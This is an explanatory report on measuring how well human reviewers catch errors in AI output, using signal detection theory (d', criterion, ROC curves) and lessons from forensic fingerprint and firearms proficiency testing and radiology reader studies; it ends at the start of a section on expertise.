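# How expertise, time limits and error rates affect people's ability to catch AI errors and deception

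## Measuring a reviewer: sensitivity and response bias

Human review of AI output means a person approves or rejects what an AI system produces before anyone acts on it. For example, a doctor signs off a drafted letter to a patient, an engineer accepts a code change, or a recruiter forwards a shortlist of applicants. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine.

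Reviewers miss some errors and reject some sound work. How often they do either depends on how well they can tell bad outputs from sound ones and how ready they are to reject. These two things are easy to confuse, and signal detection theory measures them separately. Engineers developed the theory in the 1950s for electronic receivers that had to pick radio signals out of noise (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory*, 2000), and psychologists soon applied it to people. The "signal" is whatever the observer is looking for, which for a reviewer of AI output is an error or a deception.

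### Why percent correct misleads

Suppose a reviewer gets 1,000 outputs, 10 of which contain an error. If she approves them all without reading them, she is right 990 times and scores 99%. A second reviewer reads everything, catches 8 of the 10 errors and wrongly rejects 50 sound outputs. He is right 948 times and scores 94.8%, so percent correct ranks him below the reviewer who caught no errors.

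Counting only the errors that people catch is also misleading, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. In the encyclopedia article *Signal Detection Theory*, Wixted (2026) calls it "a surprisingly common mistake" to test people on only one kind of case. An organisation makes this mistake if it plants errors among its outputs and counts how many its reviewers catch, but not how many sound outputs they reject.

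A usable measure has to start from all four things that can happen.

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| Output contains an error | Hit | Miss |
| Output is sound | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The term "correct rejection" is easy to misread, because a reviewer who makes one has approved a sound output. The term comes from experiments in which people answer "yes, there is a signal" or "no, there isn't", and it refers to a correct "no".

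Two rates carry all the information in the table. The hit rate, H, is the share of bad outputs that the reviewer rejects. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer rejects. The miss rate is 1 − H and the rate of correct rejections is 1 − F, so neither adds anything. (Medical papers use the word "sensitivity" for the hit rate. In detection theory the word has a different meaning, which comes next.)

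If p is the base rate (the share of outputs that contain an error), H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate, then the share of correct decisions is pH + (1 − p)(1 − F). When p is 1%, the hit rate has a weight of only one hundredth, so a reviewer who misses every error can still be right up to 99% of the time.

### Two curves and a cut-off

Neither H nor F measures skill alone, because both change when a reviewer merely becomes more suspicious. Separating skill from suspicion requires a model of how reviewers judge an output.

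In this model, each output leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Bad outputs raise more suspicion on average, but a well-phrased falsehood may raise hardly any, and a sound output may look odd because the topic is unfamiliar. Plotting how often each degree of suspicion occurs, separately for sound and bad outputs, gives two overlapping bell curves, with the curve for bad outputs further to the right. The reviewer picks a cut-off level of suspicion and rejects any output that exceeds it.

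The idea goes back to Gustav Fechner, who in 1860 wondered why people sometimes judge an 18-gram weight to be heavier than a 20-gram one. He proposed that sensation is a noisy measurement, so the lighter weight sometimes feels heavier. Wixted concludes that these errors are mistaken perceptions rather than guesses. Similarly, a reviewer can miss a problem without being careless, because the output may have looked fine to them.

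Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off, counted from the point midway between the peaks. Both follow from the two rates:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z takes a share and gives the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area below it, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Half the area lies below the mean, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the mean, so z(0.84) is about 1 and, by symmetry, z(0.16) is about −1. Any spreadsheet can compute z.

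To derive the formulas, we place the peak for sound outputs at 0 and the peak for bad outputs at d', give both curves a standard deviation of 1, and call the cut-off k. The share of sound outputs above k is F, so z(F) = −k. The share of bad outputs above k is H, so z(H) = d' − k. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) cancels k and leaves d', so the sensitivity score stays the same wherever the reviewer puts the cut-off. Adding the two and multiplying by −0.5 gives k − d'/2, the distance from the cut-off to the midpoint between the peaks.

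A d' of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell bad outputs from sound ones. A c of 0 means the reviewer has no bias toward accepting or rejecting. A positive c means the reviewer needs a lot of evidence to reject an output, and a negative c means little evidence is enough.

### Four invented reviewers

Give four people the same test set, with 100 bad outputs and 100 sound ones.

| Reviewer | Bad outputs rejected | Sound outputs rejected | d' | c |
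|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 50 | 7 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Beth | 84 | 31 | 1.5 | −0.25 |
| Carl | 50 | 31 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Dina | 84 | 7 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

Amir misses half the errors, while Beth misses 16% and rejects nearly a third of the sound work, yet they have the same d'. They tell good outputs from bad equally well and differ only in how readily they reject one. Percent correct is a misleading way to compare them because it also depends on how common errors are. On this test, Beth scores 76.5% and Amir 71.5%. If only 1% of outputs were bad and their hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, the ranking would reverse, with Amir scoring 93% and Beth 69%.

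If Amir's employer wants him to catch more errors, it can tell him so or stop penalising him for every output he holds up. Wixted lists instructions and incentives among the things that shift a criterion. If the complaint is that Beth blocks too much, they can also be used to make her block less. Which of the two has the better criterion depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how common errors are.

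Carl and Dina have the same criterion but differ in sensitivity. Dina catches more errors than Carl and raises fewer false alarms, and Carl could not match her on both by changing his criterion. He needs training, or something else that helps him tell bad outputs from good ones.

Amir and Carl both miss 50 errors in 100. A manager who logs only missed errors can't tell them apart, and will probably send both the same warning. If the warning makes both suspicious enough to catch 84 errors in 100, Amir becomes a strict reviewer who, like Beth, rejects 31 sound outputs in 100. Carl rejects 69 sound outputs in 100, so he now rejects most of what he sees.

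*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the usual evaluations of AI decision aids, which measure accuracy and agreement with the AI, don't show whether an aid's design has shifted its user's evidence threshold. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) makes the same point about overseers that accept or reject a recommendation. Their accuracy can change because they have become better at telling good recommendations from bad ones or because they have become more suspicious, and the two cases have opposite implications for design. The overseers in that paper are language models, so its measurements don't transfer to people, but the same reasoning applies to them.

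Criteria are not always directly comparable across studies, because many papers, including work by Parasuraman and colleagues, report β instead of c. β is the height of the signal curve at the cut-off divided by the height of the noise curve there, and it relates to c through ln β = c × d'. Carl and Dina both have a c of 0.25, but his β is 1.1 and hers is 1.9, so whether they share a criterion depends on which measure is used.

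### The ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a reviewer's hit rate against their false-alarm rate as the cut-off moves from one end of the scale to the other. It starts in the corner where the reviewer approves everything, ends in the corner where the reviewer rejects everything, and bows upwards in between. Amir and Beth are two points on the curve for a d' of 1.5. Dina's curve lies above theirs, and Carl's lies below it.

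The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes the whole curve in one number. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad output looks worse to the reviewer than a randomly chosen sound one. A reviewer who can't tell bad outputs from sound ones has a straight diagonal for a curve and an AUC of 0.5, while a perfect reviewer has an AUC of 1. Under the bell-curve model, the AUC is 0.64 for Carl, 0.86 for both Amir and Beth, and 0.96 for Dina.

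A reviewer's confidence ratings, say from 1 ("definitely sound") to 6 ("definitely bad"), are enough to draw the curve without retesting the reviewer under different instructions. Counting only the 6s as rejections gives one pair of H and F, counting the 5s and 6s gives another, and so on down the scale.

The ratings can also be used to check the model's assumption that the two curves have the same spread. The formula for d' is valid only if they do, and for AI output they may not. Some errors are much easier to spot than others, so suspicion may vary more for bad outputs than for sound ones. Suppose the curve for bad outputs peaks 1.5 units above the curve for sound outputs and is one and a half times as wide. A reviewer whose cut-off is 2 units above the peak for sound outputs rejects 37% of the bad outputs and 2% of the sound ones, which gives a d' of 1.7. If the same reviewer lowers the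 cut-off to the peak for sound outputs, the rates become 84% and 50%, and d' falls to 1.0. An experimenter who relied on the formula would wrongly report a drop in sensitivity when only the cut-off had changed.

Wixted suggests two alternatives to d'. The first, dₐ, allows the bell curves to differ in spread by dividing the distance between their peaks by a kind of average of their widths. In the example, dₐ is 1.2 at either cut-off. The second is the area under the ROC curve that the ratings trace, which requires no assumption about the shape of the bell curves. Both require more than one pair of rates, so an experimenter who records only "approve" or "reject" cannot check whether d' is sound.

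A more radical objection is that evidence sometimes doesn't come in degrees. A reviewer who looks up an invented reference in an AI-written report knows that it is fake, and one who doesn't look it up has no evidence either way. Threshold theories, which treat evidence as all-or-nothing, can predict ROC curves made of straight lines, and psychologists have argued for decades over which shape fits which task. Wixted replies that people's confidence varies by degree, which is hard to reconcile with evidence that is simply present or absent. That seems right for judgements about tone, plausibility or reasoning, but the bell curves fit less well when a check amounts to looking something up. Using percent correct doesn't avoid the dispute, because it also implies a theory of how people decide, usually one that its user has never examined.

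### When a reviewer scores 0% or 100%

The formulas don't work for a reviewer who catches every error or never rejects a sound output, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. The standard correction assumes that a longer test would have produced at least one mistake. It sets the hit rate to 1 − 0.5/N when a reviewer catches all N bad outputs, and the false-alarm rate to 0.5/N when a reviewer rejects none of N sound ones. With 25 bad outputs, a perfect hit rate becomes 0.98.

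This correction makes d' depend on the length of the test. A perfect hit rate is corrected to 0.975 on 20 bad outputs (z = 1.96) and to 0.995 on 100 (z = 2.58), so a flawless reviewer's d' is 0.6 higher on the longer test. If a test produces many perfect scores, Wixted would rather researchers fix the test than correct the scores, since the test is probably too easy or too short.

Short tests give imprecise estimates even when nobody scores 100%. Somebody who catches 8 errors out of 10 has an observed hit rate of 0.80, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.44 to 0.97. Converted into z, that interval is about two units wide, which is more than Amir's entire d'. If 1% of outputs contain errors, a reviewer has to read about 1,000 outputs to encounter 10 errors. This makes it hard to measure reviewers from their ordinary work, which is one argument for proficiency tests,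 where the tester knows the true answers and decides how many outputs with errors to include.

### Oversight of AI as a detection task

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed that researchers analyse human oversight in terms of sensitivity and response bias. They consider oversight effective when it reliably reduces the risks of using a system, which requires overseers to detect errors reliably. Sensitivity is how well a person detects errors, and response bias is the person's tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive. The paper also gives examples of features of the task, the system and the person that may affect either.

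The paper is a theoretical proposal, valuable for what it asks others to measure. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes what happens without such measurement. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that somebody has told the overseer about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, but this doesn't show whether the overseer catches errors. Finding that out requires letting overseers work for a while and counting what they catch and what they wrongly override, which takes money and people who know how to run such studies.

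In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe three ways in which oversight can reduce harm: detecting errors, taking over when the system fails, and working with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. They also warn that overseers can introduce inaccuracies and biases of their own, which show up in the false-alarm rate but not in a count of caught errors. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) use detection theory to model the checking tasks in a job test that candidates take with a live AI assistant.

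In the more ambitious part of their proposal, Langer and colleagues argue that "error" should cover unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. Inaccuracy is straightforward to analyse, since a scan either shows a haemorrhage or doesn't. To analyse unfairness, somebody must first choose a standard for which outputs count as unfair.

Merritt (2026), in *A missed opportunity*, makes a similar point about research on prejudice, arguing that existing quantitative studies of how people recognise subtle prejudice mix up skill at telling prejudiced events from innocent ones with a general tendency to call ambiguous events prejudiced. Two people who disagree about an incident may differ in either. Psychologists linked detection theory to the subject in 1998, but Merritt says few have used its methods to study how people recognise prejudice, partly because this requires a large set of incidents for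 which the researcher can defend a label of prejudiced or innocent.

### When the truth is in dispute

Detection theory is hard to extend to fairness because it assumes that every output is either bad or sound, and that whoever scores the reviewer knows which.

Whether a reviewer's rejection counts as a hit or a false alarm can depend on whose standard defines an error. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, illustrate this with a hiring example from Langer, Baum and Schlicker. The provider of a system that selects candidates for interview declares the output fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the most successful group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system picks three women and four men. The selection rates are 0.30 and 0.40, a ratio of 75%, so the shortlist is unfair by the provider's rule. But the employer may consider the same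 shortlist fair. One more woman would have made the rates equal. EU non-discrimination law has relied less on statistics than on context and judicial intuition. If the overseer rejects the shortlist, her decision is a hit by the provider's rule and a false alarm by the employer's view, and a court might side with either.

The 80% rule in the example applies to the shortlist as a whole, so no single candidate's result can violate it. An overseer who sees candidates one at a time cannot detect the problem, however skilled she is. Gaube and colleagues therefore assign group fairness to a slower kind of oversight, which monitors aggregate data over days or weeks.

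A dispute over the standard can sharply lower a reviewer's scores even when her decisions stay the same. Suppose an overseer reviews 100 shortlists, 50 of which are unfair by the provider's rule. She rejects 40 of the unfair ones and 10 of the fair ones, for a d' of 1.7. A lawyer then reviews the same shortlists and disagrees with the rule in 20 cases, judging 10 that the overseer had rightly rejected to be fair and 10 that she had rightly approved to be unfair. By the lawyer's standard there are still 50 unfair shortlists, but the overseer rejected only 30 of them, along with 20 fair ones, so her d' drops to 0.5.

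A d' for fairness therefore means little unless it is reported with the standard used, and the tester should fix that standard before the test begins. Scoring the same decisions under two or three standards takes little work and shows how much d' depends on the choice. Dropping the contested cases leaves the clear ones, which are probably easier, so the resulting d' will overstate every reviewer's sensitivity. For some decisions, no outside standard exists. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that only another legal procedure can test the outcome of a legal procedure.

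Parasuraman and colleagues address a milder form of the problem, in which the truth is a matter of degree. In their air traffic control example, two aircraft are in conflict when they come within 5 nautical miles of each other horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. But a controller may treat a gap of 8 miles as urgent when many planes are climbing and descending, and be unconcerned by a gap of 6 miles in level cruise. They therefore score each event as a signal to some degree s between 0 and 1, and each response as a "yes" to some degree r. One event can then count partly as a hit and partly as a false alarm. The hit portion is the smaller of s and r, and the false-alarm portion is any amount by which r exceeds s. If an AI-written contract is flawed to degree 0.7 and the reviewer rejects it outright, the decision counts as 0.7 of a hit and 0.3 of a false alarm. Summing these portions over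 all cases gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, from which d' and c are calculated as before.

This suits errors that vary in seriousness, as most errors in AI output do, but somebody has to supply the function that turns a case into a number between 0 and 1. For aircraft, that function can start from a distance measured by radar. For a shortlist, it would have to start from one of the competing definitions of fairness, and Langer and colleagues note that no system can satisfy all of them at once.

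## How forensic and medical examiners are tested, and what carries over to AI review

Calculating a reviewer's d' requires knowing which outputs were bad. The right answer is also hard to establish in forensic and medical work. A forensic laboratory can't be certain who left a fingerprint at a crime scene, and a radiologist may wait years to learn whether a shadow on a scan was cancer. Both professions therefore test people on cases whose answers the tester already knows. Forensic scientists have argued publicly about how to do this, partly because courts rely on the results, and an organisation that tests its AI reviewers could easily repeat their mistakes.

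### Building a test

A fingerprint examiner compares a latent print, the often smudged mark left on an object, with a clean print from a known person, and decides whether the same finger made both. The signal is that both prints came from the same finger, so a false alarm is a false identification and a miss is a false exclusion.

Robson, Searston and colleagues (2024), in *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching*, describe a fingerprint-matching test they built from a pool of 48 pairs of prints whose true sources were known. Each participant judged 24 pairs, 12 from the same finger and 12 from different fingers. The researchers chose pairs that made matches and non-matches very hard to tell apart. Anyone can see that two clearly different prints don't match, so almost everybody would have a low false-alarm rate on a test without look-alikes.

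The participants were 44 working examiners and 44 people with no training, matched on age, gender and education. Each examiner was paired with a novice who saw the same pairs in the same order, so getting easy pairs would help both. Participants rated each pair from 1 ("sure different") to 12 ("sure same") and received no feedback. The researchers counted ratings of 7 and above as "same" to calculate hit and false-alarm rates, and used the full scale to draw ROC curves. The examiners were right on 83% of trials and the novices on 59%.

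With only 12 pairs of each kind, the test can compare groups, but it can't rank individual examiners with any precision.

Robson and colleagues then simulated the experiment many times, changing one feature at a time, to see which design choices distort the results. They made five recommendations.

1. Use equal numbers of same-source and different-source pairs. Otherwise percent correct rewards whichever leaning happens to suit the mix. In the simulations, the cautious experts scored much closer to the novices when most pairs came from the same source, although their skill had not changed. d' and AUC hardly moved.
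2. Record "inconclusive" separately from a forced choice between "same" and "different". An examiner who can skip the hard cases can raise their own score by skipping more of them.
3. Include a comparison group. A high score may reflect skill or an easy test, and only a group without the skill can show which. People with no formal fingerprint experience have solved many of the items on one commercial proficiency test.
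4. Give each participant a random or counterbalanced selection of cases. Suppose a useless training course comes between two tests of 24 pairs, and the second test happens to contain three easy pairs. In the simulations, this was enough to produce a statistically significant "improvement" more than half the time.
5. Use as many cases as is practical, because short tests give unreliable estimates. Length alone doesn't cure a bad selection, though. With four easy pairs in the second test, the false improvement remained significant more than half the time until the tests had grown to as many as 96 pairs, or 192 when AUC was the measure.

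### The FBI-Noblis study

After the FBI misidentified a fingerprint from the 2004 Madrid bombing, a review committee recommended that the bureau measure how well examiners perform. The FBI ran the resulting study, *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011), with Noblis, a scientific nonprofit. Each of the 169 examiners judged about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. In 520 of those pairs, both prints came from the same finger, and in the other 224 they came from different fingers. To find similar prints from different fingers, the researchers searched an FBI database holding the prints of more than 58 million people. Examiners had several weeks to finish and could call a latent print unusable, identify it as a match, exclude it as a match or answer "inconclusive".

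When the latent print was good enough to identify someone, examiners made six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of different-source pairs, a rate of 0.1%. They wrongly excluded 7.5% of same-source pairs. Five examiners made a false identification, but 85% made at least one false exclusion. Ulery and colleagues attribute the imbalance partly to a professional culture that regards false identifications as the more serious error.

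Detection theory can quantify that culture. The published percentages imply that examiners identified about 61% of the same-source pairs. If every other answer counts as a "no", the group had a d' of about 3.3, meaning they were very good at telling same-source pairs from different-source pairs, and a c of about 1.3, meaning they were very reluctant to declare a match.

These error rates don't measure how often fingerprint evidence in court is wrong. Most participants were volunteers, and all of them knew they were being tested. They also worked alone, whereas laboratories usually have a second examiner verify an identification. No two examiners in the study made the same false identification, so an independent second examination would have caught all six. But in real casework, verifiers often know the first examiner's conclusion. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*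 (Scurich and Albright, 2026) cites a study of firearms casework in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the verifier did not know it.

The 0.1% is the share of different-source comparisons that examiners wrongly judged to be from the same source. NIJ, the US Justice Department's research agency, misreads it as a share of identifications when it explains that examiners were wrong once in every 1,000 times they said two prints came from the same source. In the study, about 0.2% of identifications were wrong, and that figure depends on what share of the pairs come from the same finger. Suppose examiners with the same rates compare 100,000 pairs, of which only 1,000 come from the same finger. They make about 610 correct identifications and about 145 false ones, so nearly a fifth of their identifications are wrong. Likewise, a manager cannot work out from an AI reviewer's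 false-alarm rate alone how many of the reviewer's rejections are mistaken.

*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025) reports a newer study with 156 examiners. When two prints came from different sources, 0.2% of responses were false identifications, and when they came from the same source, 4.2% were false exclusions. These percentages include prints that examiners judged unusable, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. One examiner made most of the false identifications. The average error rate of a team of ten AI reviewers may likewise mostly reflect one person's mistakes.

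### What to do with "inconclusive"

Forensic examiners may answer "inconclusive" instead of making a decision. Albright (2022), in *How to make better forensic decisions*, describes this option as adding a second cut-off. The examiner identifies everything above the upper cut-off, excludes everything below the lower one and answers "inconclusive" in between. Moving the cut-offs apart lowers the error rate on the cases examiners do decide, even if their skill doesn't improve, because they then decide only the cases they find easy.

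Scurich and Albright analysed a 2023 proficiency test whose error rate depends on how inconclusive answers are scored. Examiners compared four bullets with bullets from a known gun, which had fired none of the four. One bullet came from a different type of firearm and was easy to exclude. On the other three, examiners gave 161 false identifications, 272 correct eliminations and 407 inconclusive answers.

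| Inconclusive answers count as | Errors | Answers counted | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 161 | 840 | 19% |
| Missing | 161 | 433 | 37% |
| Wrong | 568 | 840 | 68% |

The testing company counted them as correct, because "inconclusive" was the most common answer.

Defenders of that practice say an inconclusive answer can't be an error because it makes no claim about the source. Real bullets are also sometimes too damaged for anyone to decide. But under this scoring, an examiner who always answers "inconclusive" gets a perfect score. Scurich and Albright argue that the answer can be wrong when the material clearly supports a conclusion, since it may then reflect poor training or a lack of confidence.

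Treating inconclusive answers as missing data discards information. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, a study of 228 firearms examiners, found that they answered "inconclusive" more often when the cartridge cases came from different guns, so an inconclusive answer is some evidence that the guns differed. When examiners gave a definite answer, they were right more than 99% of the time for both same-gun and different-gun pairs. Counting inconclusive answers in the total lowered the share of correct answers to 93.4% for same-gun pairs and 63.5% for different-gun pairs.

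Albright would remove the option to decline, so examiners would have to choose for every pair and rate their confidence on an eight-level scale, which yields seven cut-offs and an ROC curve. Critics reply that such a test doesn't resemble casework, where examiners can decline. Robson and colleagues avoid the conflict by asking separate questions about the source and whether the evidence is sufficient for a conclusion.

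That solution suits AI review, where "inconclusive" usually means passing an output to a colleague. Testers can have the reviewer approve or reject each output, then say whether they would have passed it on. The first answer measures sensitivity, and the second shows how much work the reviewer would hand to others.

### Declared and blind tests

In a declared test, people know they are being tested. *Blind testing in firearms* notes that these tests differ from casework in packaging, paperwork and distribution, even though laboratories ask analysts to treat them as routine.

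The Houston Forensic Science Center has tried to avoid this since 2015 by slipping mock cases into ordinary work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) explains that the centre first studied how evidence reached each section, so that its mock cases would arrive in the same way. Examiners sometimes recognised the mock cases anyway. According to Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026), one examiner noticed that a supposedly new gun smelled too old. The laboratory's head offered a gift card to anyone who spotted a test and charged examiners a dollar for each real case they mistook for a test.

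In a 2025 paper, the psychologist Nicholas Scurich and colleagues at the laboratory reported that examiners who recognised a test were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive" than those who did not. This fits earlier findings that examiners called more than 50% of comparisons inconclusive in studies where they knew they were being tested, but reported in a survey that they did so in only about 20% of their casework.

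The evidence is limited. The forensic statistics centre CSAFE counts 51 blind firearms cases between 2015 and 2021, and Undark reports that only three of 11 examiners recognised tests. The recognised tests were not a random sample, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways. Other researchers dispute the analysis, and the journal has opened an investigation into the paper.

If the effect is real, it is a change in examiners' cut-off, meaning how willing they are to commit to a conclusion. A test that examiners know is a test might then still measure their sensitivity fairly well, but poorly reflect the cut-off they use at work. For AI review, I expect the direction of the effect to be hard to predict, since a reviewer who expects planted errors may reject more.

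Blind testing should be easier with AI outputs than with guns. Ulery and colleagues thought blind testing might be feasible where casework is fully electronic but impractical for most agencies that handle physical evidence. An employer can put a test output into a reviewer's ordinary queue without faking any packaging. Reviewers can still recognize a test, for instance if it includes a customer number that doesn't exist.

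### Separating the examiner from the case

Average error rates also hide large differences between people. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, 173 examiners made 8,640 comparisons. About 80% of the examiners made no errors on bullets, and a small number made most of the errors. But ranking people by raw score is risky when each has seen a different set of cases.

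Item response models, which come from educational testing, deal with this by estimating each person's skill and each case's difficulty together. The simplest is the Rasch model:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the examiner's skill and b is the difficulty of the case. When the two are equal, the examiner has a 50% chance of being right. An examiner whose skill is 1 above the difficulty has a 73% chance, and one whose skill is 1 below it has a 27% chance. A case gets a high difficulty score if people who do well on other cases tend to get it wrong. This scoring only works if the examiners' selections of cases overlap, so that several people judge the same case.

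Statisticians have fitted the Rasch model to the FBI-Noblis data. Examiners who had all scored between 94% and 96% differed substantially in estimated skill, because some had faced harder pairs than others. The analysis treated inconclusive answers as missing, so the dispute over how to score those answers also applies to its skill estimates.

For AI review, the Rasch model has a further drawback. It predicts whether an answer is correct, and a suspicious reviewer tends to be correct on bad outputs and wrong on sound ones. A model of rejections keeps the two apart. If P is the chance that a reviewer rejects an output, then

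z(P) = −c + d'/2 + u for a bad output

z(P) = −c − d'/2 + u for a sound output

The reviewer has a sensitivity d' and a criterion c, as before. The new term, u, is how much more suspicious this output looks than others of its kind. If u is 0 for every output, the two lines give the usual formulas for d' and c. A subtle error has a negative u, so missing it counts less against the reviewer than missing an obvious one.

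### Reader studies in radiology

*Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (2024) compares firearms examination with reading mammograms. In both, a trained person looks at images and makes a subjective yes-or-no decision. Radiologists usually test such decisions with a reader study, in which many readers judge the same cases.

To test radiologists, researchers collect scans and use biopsies or years of follow-up to establish which ones show cancer. Screening finds only a few cancers per thousand women, so they include a much higher proportion of cancers than a clinic would see. Each radiologist reads every scan and rates how suspicious it looks. To compare two ways of working, such as reading with and without software, the same radiologists read the scans both ways, several weeks apart so that they forget the cases. The researchers then calculate each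 radiologist's AUC under each condition and compare the results.

Because every reader sees every case, the researchers can tell variation between readers from variation between cases. For an average score such as percent correct, the uncertainty has three parts:

SE² = V(readers)/R + V(cases)/C + V(rest)/(R × C)

SE is the standard error, R is the number of readers, C is the number of cases, and each V is a variance. Suppose the variances are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.15. With 5 readers and 100 cases, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points. Using 50 readers reduces it to 3.4, but no number of readers can bring it below 3.0, because the 100 cases may be unusually easy or hard. With only 10 cases, the minimum is 9.5 points. An experiment in which thousands of people judge the same ten AI outputs can therefore measure their accuracy on those outputs precisely, but gives only a rough estimate of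 their accuracy on others.

### One output, several errors

A fingerprint comparison has one correct answer, but an AI-written report may contain several errors. Scoring reviewers on whether they notice any error in a report can therefore overstate the share of errors they catch. Suppose a report contains three errors and a reviewer has a 40% chance of noticing each one, independently of the others. The reviewer will notice at least one error in 78% of such reports (1 − 0.6³), but will miss 60% of the errors on average.

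Length increases false alarms in the same way. A reviewer who wrongly objects to 2% of sound sentences will object to something in about a third of sound 20-sentence outputs. The tester should therefore use bad and sound outputs of similar length and record how many errors each bad output contains.

A reviewer can also reject a bad output for the wrong reason, by objecting to a correct sentence and missing the false one. An approve-or-reject test counts this as a hit. Some reader studies in radiology avoid the problem by asking readers to mark the suspicious spot and giving credit only if the mark is in the right place. Reviewers of AI text can similarly highlight the sentence they object to. But a reviewer may correctly sense that an output contains an error without being able to locate it, so it makes sense to report both the approve-or-reject score and the location score.

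### Whose answer is the right one?

Which finger left a print is a fact that doesn't depend on what examiners think, but when a test uses a summary or a piece of advice, the tester may have nothing better to check answers against than the opinion of a panel of experts.

Forensic testing shows what can go wrong when testers use a panel's consensus as the answer key, which Scurich and Albright call consensus scoring. If most of the panel overlooks an error, a reviewer who finds it is marked as raising a false alarm. In the 2023 bullet test, consensus scoring counted "inconclusive" as correct even though the known gun had fired none of the bullets. Testers should instead use a source document or a calculation where one can settle whether an output is right. Where only judgement is available, reporting how often the panel members disagreed at least tells readers how firm the answer key is.

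The same test had two other faults that an AI version could share. Some examiners assumed that at least one bullet had to match, and a few said this had led them to guess. Reviewers who expect an error in every batch may guess too, so the instructions should say that a batch can contain any number of errors, including none. The test kits also differed. One laboratory bought two sets and found clear marks on the bullets in one but not the other, although the same guns had fired both. A language model can likewise give different answers to the same prompt, so a tester who wants to compare reviewers should save the outputs and show everyone the saved text.

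### A verified reference and one known alteration

Test designers can be sure a case contains an error by planting it themselves. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) describes a protocol that starts with a case whose answer an expert has verified, then makes a copy with exactly one fact changed. Since everything else stays the same, a difference in how an evaluator responds to the two versions should come from that fact. The verified version is used to measure false alarms.

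Lavinda's example is a student's report on making adipic acid from cyclohexene. The student starts with 2.75 millilitres of cyclohexene, which could produce at most 3.97 grams of the acid, and obtains 2.20 grams, a yield of 55.5%. One altered copy of the report changes millilitres to litres, and another gives a melting point about 18 °C too low.

The evaluator in this pilot was the free version of ChatGPT, so the results don't measure human reviewers. Lavinda asked it to assess the verified report and five altered ones, each in a new conversation, and it detected three of the five alterations. When she then told it that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong, it detected all five. The remark also made it raise speculative doubts about the verified report, although it kept the correct yield. A lower criterion would produce both effects. With only one sound report and one run per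 version, the pilot can't show whether sensitivity also changed.

The litre version illustrates how planted errors can differ from natural ones. The planted error was a single wrong unit, inconsistent with the rest of the report. ChatGPT accepted the 2.75 litres, concluded that the hydrogen peroxide must have run out first, and built a coherent calculation on that basis, with a plausible yield of 51.2%. A person who checks only whether ChatGPT's assessment is internally consistent would find less to object to than someone who reads the altered report itself.

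This suggests a way to obtain realistic errors with a known cause. The tester puts a mistake in the AI's input rather than its output, collects the outputs that reflect the mistake, and gives them to reviewers along with the source material. The tester still has to check each output, since the AI may have added other errors. Because this test covers only errors that begin with a bad input, the tester can also collect mistakes that users have found in past outputs and compare how often reviewers catch each type. If reviewers catch planted errors much more often than natural ones, a test made only of planted errors overstates the reviewers' hit rate.

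Lavinda also found that detecting an error and repairing it need separate scores. After ChatGPT recognised the mistaken unit, it still gave the yield as 51.2% instead of 55.5%. A human reviewer who corrects outputs rather than rejecting them could also recognise an error but correct it wrongly, and a tester who recorded only detection would miss the failed correction.

Testing people requires a slightly different design from testing chatbots, because a person who has read the verified report will recognise the altered one, whereas a chatbot in a new conversation has no memory of the previous version. For each case, half the reviewers should therefore see the verified version and half the altered version, with the halves swapped for the next case. Every reviewer then contributes to both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and across the group the two rates come from nearly identical texts.

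Changing only one fact is hard. Lavinda's melting-point version also described the product as pure, and a version with too little hydrogen peroxide stated the amount in two ways that didn't agree, which an evaluator could have noticed without knowing any chemistry. A comparison group of people outside the field would help expose such clues, since they should do little better than chance if finding the error takes expertise.

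The verified versions can be wrong too. Dina, the invented reviewer, rejects 84% of bad outputs and 7% of sound ones. If 5% of the supposedly sound outputs in her test contain an error that the tester missed, she rejects most of those too, and the tester records each rejection as a false alarm. Her measured false-alarm rate rises to 11% and her measured d' falls from 2.5 to 2.2. These missed errors lower better reviewers' scores more, so when a strong reviewer rejects a "sound" output, the tester should check it again before scoring the answer.

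## What expertise changes

An organisation worried about missed errors may look for reviewers with more expertise. Experts might be better at telling bad outputs from sound ones, or they might only be more cautious. If they are only more cautious, the organisation could get the same result more cheaply by changing the instructions it gives its current reviewers.

The best evidence comes from fingerprint studies, in which researchers showed experts and novices the same cases and knew the right answers. The results below are from a test of 44 working examiners and 44 matched novices, with a match counted as the signal.

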